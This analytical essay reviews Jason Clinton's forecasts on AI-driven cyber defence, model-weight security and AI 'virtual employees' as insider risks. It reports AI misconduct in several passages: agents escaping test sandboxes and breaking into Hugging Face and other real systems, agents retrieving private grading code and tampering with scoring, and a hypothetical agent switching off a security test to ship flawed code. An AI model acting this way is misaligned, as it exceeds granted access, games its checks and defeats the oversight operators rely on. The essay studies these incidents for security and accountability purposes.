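Clinton's June talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) was titled "The Defender Advantage Has a Single Point of Failure". Its abstract in the summit programme connects his forecasts about attackers with his older concern about model weights.

Clinton expects that in 2028 to 2031, every automated system that software companies use to build, test and release code will run a Mythos-class model, meaning one about as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. He calls the result "the permanent defender advantage". A company can examine its own program before release, with full access to the code, while an attacker has to wait for the finished product. If both have equally good models, the attacker should find little that the company has not already repaired.

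It is hard to show that defenders' advantage would be permanent. A better model may find flaws that the previous one missed, and Microsoft reports that AI is finding further problems in code its engineers had already studied closely. The advantage would last only if flaws eventually ran out or if defenders got each new model first. Old equipment that nobody updates would also remain vulnerable long after new software had improved. Attackers do not always need a software flaw, either. The criminals who broke into Colonial Pipeline logged in with a stolen password.

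So far, defenders have gained more in finding flaws than in fixing them. Anthropic gave selected companies early access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and quotes a security executive as saying that discovery was outpacing patching. A speaker at the teiss round table said that a patch for open-source software took 47 days on average to become available. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Clinton's forecast concerns new software, which a company can hold back until it has fixed the flaws, so these delays are a stronger reason to doubt that 2027 will be easy than to doubt that 2031 will be better.

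His second premise is that everything depends on the weights of the model doing the checking, and that if they leak, "the advantage inverts overnight". This is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If the advantage comes from checking software before release, it survives a leak, because a thief running the stolen model would mostly find flaws that the company had already used it to fix. A leak would do the most damage early on, when attackers could use the model against software not yet checked or patched.

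It is also hard to reconcile with the forecast about open-weight models. If those models match Mythos within 7 to 10 months, a theft brings the danger forward by at most that long. That time is still valuable when a patch takes weeks to write and longer to reach everyone, and securing the weights of each new model gives defenders a new head start. But "overnight" describes a theft in the next year or two much better than one in 2031, when Clinton expects most new software to have little left to exploit.

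Clinton's third premise is that the world will turn to open-weight models if defenders can't rely on getting the best closed ones. Access had just become a practical problem, because American export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos for a time. Such controls can't take back an open-weight model that defenders have already downloaded. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports security leaders' complaint that the limits put defenders at a disadvantage.

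Anthropic's own caution has a similar drawback. Companies outside Project Glasswing had to defend themselves without a model that their better-connected competitors were using, and small open-source projects are least able to wait. Wider access helps them but also gives attackers more accounts to steal or buy. Anthropic has widened access gradually. It opened the programme to another 150 organisations by June and later introduced several tiers of access for security teams, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

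Clinton's remedy is confidential computing, which hides the weights from whoever operates the machine. He told the summit that developers need it to run advanced models safely in many different data centres. It would ease the conflict between the second and third premises, since Anthropic could offer Mythos in more places without trusting each host with the weights. It would not help customers excluded by export rules, or slow a rival developer whose next coding model turns out to be good at hacking.

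## AI "virtual employees": the 2025 prediction and its security problems

Protecting a model's weights does not control what the model does once a company gives it a login. Clinton raised that problem in April 2025, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away*. The article reports that Anthropic expected virtual employees to "begin roaming corporate networks in the next year". That wording is the reporter's paraphrase, and the word "begin" matters because it limits the prediction to when virtual employees would first appear.

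Clinton used the term "virtual employee" to mean an AI agent with its own memories, role in the company, and corporate account and password. Most agents in 2025 did one defined task, such as responding to alerts about phishing emails. Clinton expected virtual employees to have far more autonomy.

Companies already gave programs their own logins, called service accounts, which administrators normally limit to what each program needs. A backup program, for example, is allowed to read the database and write to the backup store, and it will need the same access next year. But a virtual employee would get assignments that nobody had in mind when they created its account.

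### The Las Vegas version

Clinton gave a fuller description and later dates in his Las Vegas talk. The AI would have a name, a Slack account, an email account and a virtual desktop (a remotely operated computer in a data centre). It would go through the company's onboarding and listen in on its team's meetings. Clinton expected the first startups to sell a rough version in "roughly eight to nine months", with wider effects across the economy in 18 to 36 months.

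He spoke at a conference that ran from 23 to 25 September 2025, according to IT Revolution's *Enterprise Tech Leadership Summit* (2025). His forecast therefore put the first products between late May and late June 2026, and the wider effects between late March 2027 and late September 2028. The date for the first products is a month or two later than the April 2026 deadline from the Axios interview, but the forecast is also more specific, because it is about a product that a startup sells.

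### Agents as insiders

Clinton's security argument starts with the example of an agent making a PowerPoint slide on a virtual desktop. The agent needs a web browser and access to Office 365 or Google Workspace. Those products are designed for people, so the agent needs a person's account, which usually gives access to much more than one slide deck.

Clinton expected agents to gain permissions the way new employees do, starting with none and collecting more as colleagues and managers come to trust them. He concluded that relying on narrowly limited service accounts "doesn't really make sense anymore" as models get smarter, and that the risk looks more like insider threat, meaning harm done by someone with legitimate access or through that person's account. Even without bad intentions, an agent might follow instructions that an outsider hid in a document, or finish its task in a way nobody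 would have approved.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took a similar view in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, he argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

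Microsoft's technical documentation supports the point about permissions. It distinguishes agents by how they get access. An agent acting for a user uses that user's access for the length of a request, an agent acting as an application has a fixed set of permissions, and an agent with its own user identity has "persistent, accumulative access". Microsoft also warns of a way data can leak that Clinton did not discuss in Las Vegas. Anyone who can message such an agent may get answers based on everything the agent can read, so an employee who can't open the salary file could ask the agent what is in it.

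Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, suggests that service accounts still fit better than Clinton expected. The product puts Claude into a customer's Slack channels as a shared colleague. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Claude posts under its own app account and queries company data through a service account that an administrator creates. Each private channel has a separate identity, so Claude in the legal channel can't read the engineers' code unless an administrator has allowed it there. Revoking an identity ends Claude's access everywhere it was used.

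Under this design, permissions grow only when an administrator adds them. They may still grow a lot, since the teams that get the most out of Claude give it "generous access from the start", according to Anthropic. A channel member without access to a code repository can also have Claude read it if the channel's settings give Claude access. Clinton was right about the pressure towards wide access but wrong that it would make service accounts obsolete.

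### Detection and its false alarms

Clinton thought companies were under so much pressure to deploy agents quickly that they could not build complete preventive defences first. He thought they would have more success detecting misbehaviour and responding to it, as security teams already do with human insiders.

He had in mind user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), software that builds a profile of what each account normally does, such as which files it opens and when, and raises an alarm when the account departs from it. For example, it would alert the security team if a marketing account that usually reads ten files a day suddenly copied the customer database. Clinton said UEBA had been a fad about five years earlier and had turned out to be "way too noisy".

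The alerts are noisy because real attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and ten of them are harmful. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless actions raises about 1,009 alarms a day, about 1,000 of them false. At five minutes each, checking them takes 84 hours, the full working day of more than ten people. Analysts with that workload soon start closing alarms without looking properly.

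Agents could make this worse. Their work varies more than a backup program's, and a new version of the underlying model may change an agent's behaviour overnight, making its old profile useless. But an agent usually has a written request for each task and a log of every step it took. Clinton wanted to compare an agent's behaviour with what a human had asked it to do, which is a better baseline than its past behaviour. A second model could read the log and flag steps that don't fit the request. That model would need to judge the steps accurately enough to reduce false alarms sufficiently, and Clinton gave no figures.

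Anthropic has since run into the problem in a related area. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that its staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

The same post describes a security drive that Anthropic began in April 2026, partly because its internal use of agents had outgrown traditional access controls and monitoring. Much of the work was preventive, such as cutting the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems and setting computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. To make time for it, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Clinton's premise that companies won't have time for prevention probably holds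 for most of Anthropic's customers, who can't reassign staff and pause features in this way. They have also had to wait for detection tools. Microsoft (2026) released its continuously updated view of agent risk only in November 2026, and only as a preview.

### Who is responsible

As an example of an agent going wrong, Clinton told Axios that an AI employee might hack the continuous integration system, which tests new code and merges it before release, while completing a task. "In an old world, that's a punishable offense," he said, and asked who is responsible when an agent does this after running "for a couple of weeks."

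Suppose an engineer asks an agent to make a payment page faster and leaves it to work for two weeks. In the first week, a colleague gives the agent access to the test settings to fix a slow test. In the second week, the agent's new code fails a security test. The agent still has that access, so it switches the test off, and the flawed code goes out to customers. Two-party control would have stopped the agent from switching off the test, provided the second person read the request.

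The engineer never asked for this, and the colleague had a sensible reason to grant access. The model's developer may have trained it to put too much weight on finishing tasks, but did not help set up the account. Customers harmed by the flaw would most naturally hold the company that ran the agent responsible. Someone inside that company has to be responsible for the agent's actions, and products now reflect this. Microsoft (2025) places each of its "agentic users" under a human sponsor in the organisation chart.

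Clinton wanted tools that show what an AI employee's account is doing, because a sponsor can't do much about an agent whose actions she can't see. He also wanted a new class of account for these workers. With a separate account, the log at least records the agent's actions under its own name. If the agent had used the engineer's login, the log would show the engineer switching off the test.

Agents now have the kind of access the example requires. In June 2026, Claude Tag was approving and merging 65 percent of the code changes from Anthropic's product team, according to an Anthropic product head cited in *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (Nolan, 2026).

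Models have also broken into real systems, though during security evaluations rather than in office jobs. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. One part of the incident closely resembles Clinton's example. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

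Anthropic then searched its records and disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Irregular, the security company that wrote the confidential-inference paper with Anthropic, was testing them with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice target. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

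Blame is hard to divide between the evaluators and the models. The evaluators had told Claude that it had no internet access, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. But Anthropic also faulted the models, which were willing to do harm to solve a narrow exercise and may have explained away evidence that their targets were real. Unintended internet access can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a British government test whose organisers had deliberately given it access. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

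The slow detection is also discouraging. According to McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, the earliest break-in happened in April, and Anthropic found it only when it went back through 141,006 test runs in July. The company had complete transcripts all along but had generally reviewed only a sample of them.

An Anthropic experiment suggests how a developer could end up with the agent in Clinton's example. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked internal systems and tampered with the program that scored it. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree in comparable tests. Customers cannot inspect how a developer trained a model, which is a reason to hold developers partly responsible.

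California is asking a court to do so. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. But OpenAI both built and ran the agents, so even a ruling against it would not settle how to divide the blame when a company runs an agent built on someone else's model.

### Whether the prediction came true

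The best-documented virtual employees are at BNY, a large New York bank that calls them "digital employees". They had individual logins by early July 2025, less than three months after Clinton's interview, according to Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025). By October, BNY had more than 100 of them, with email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025).

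BNY had nearly 140 of them by May 2026, according to Windpress' *Banking on change* (2026), a repost of an article by Microsoft, which supplies the bank with software. Their work is narrower than the job title suggests. One reads the address on an international payment, works out whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Australia, and submits the corrected payment to a human. BNY limits their scope so that it can trust and audit the results. Clinton expected companies to outgrow this approach.

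Later products had more of the features he described. Microsoft began a limited release of its agentic users in mid-November 2025. Claude Tag came out on 23 June 2026, just inside the window from the Las Vegas talk, though it was only a research preview and came from Anthropic itself. Nolan names Viktor as a startup that was already selling a similar tool, and The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* reports that such startups had raised tens of millions.

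Google announced agents with their own identity in April 2026. Its newest workplace agent, which has its own email, was still in private preview for business customers in October, according to *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026).

| Feature | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | BNY's digital employees had logins by July 2025 | Correct, and early |
| Role | Each has assigned work and a human supervisor at BNY | Correct |
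| Memory | Microsoft's agentic users learn from past interactions; Claude Tag keeps what it learns in a channel | Correct for products in limited release |
| Long autonomy | Google offers agents that run for hours or days; BNY's payment agents hand their work to a human | Partly correct; weeks of unsupervised work remain unproven |
| Presence in meetings (Las Vegas talk only) | Microsoft lists meetings among the things its agentic users can join | Available, with little sign of regular use |

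In *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised*, an article for the technology site Futurism marking the interview's first anniversary, Wilkins (2026) called the forecast "dead wrong", citing security failures and a study arguing that AI agents could never be reliable. Wilkins treats "virtual employees" as another name for AI agents in general and does not mention BNY. Companies can still buy unreliable agents, even if they may be a bad purchase, and Clinton had predicted that virtual employees would both arrive and cause trouble. Wilkins's point about incentives is stronger, since Anthropic began selling its own virtual employee two months later.

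Clinton was right, at least about accounts and roles, if "begin" means first deployments, which happened months before his April 2026 deadline. He was wrong if it means common use, which had still not happened by December. In May, Microsoft (2026) offered full support for agents that work for a user or in the background, but only a preview for those that join a team with their own access. Organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Microsoft's management system by November, but that figure covers agents of every kind, including assistants that use an employee's own permissions. Most of the attention that month was still on individual use, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft thinks it can make agentic AI work for the whole company* (2026). Nolan's reasons for slow adoption include untrained staff, data scattered across teams, and fear of leaks.

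Clinton's later remarks suggest that his prediction was about first deployments. In Las Vegas he distinguished the rough early products from the wider change, for which he gave a period starting in late March 2027.
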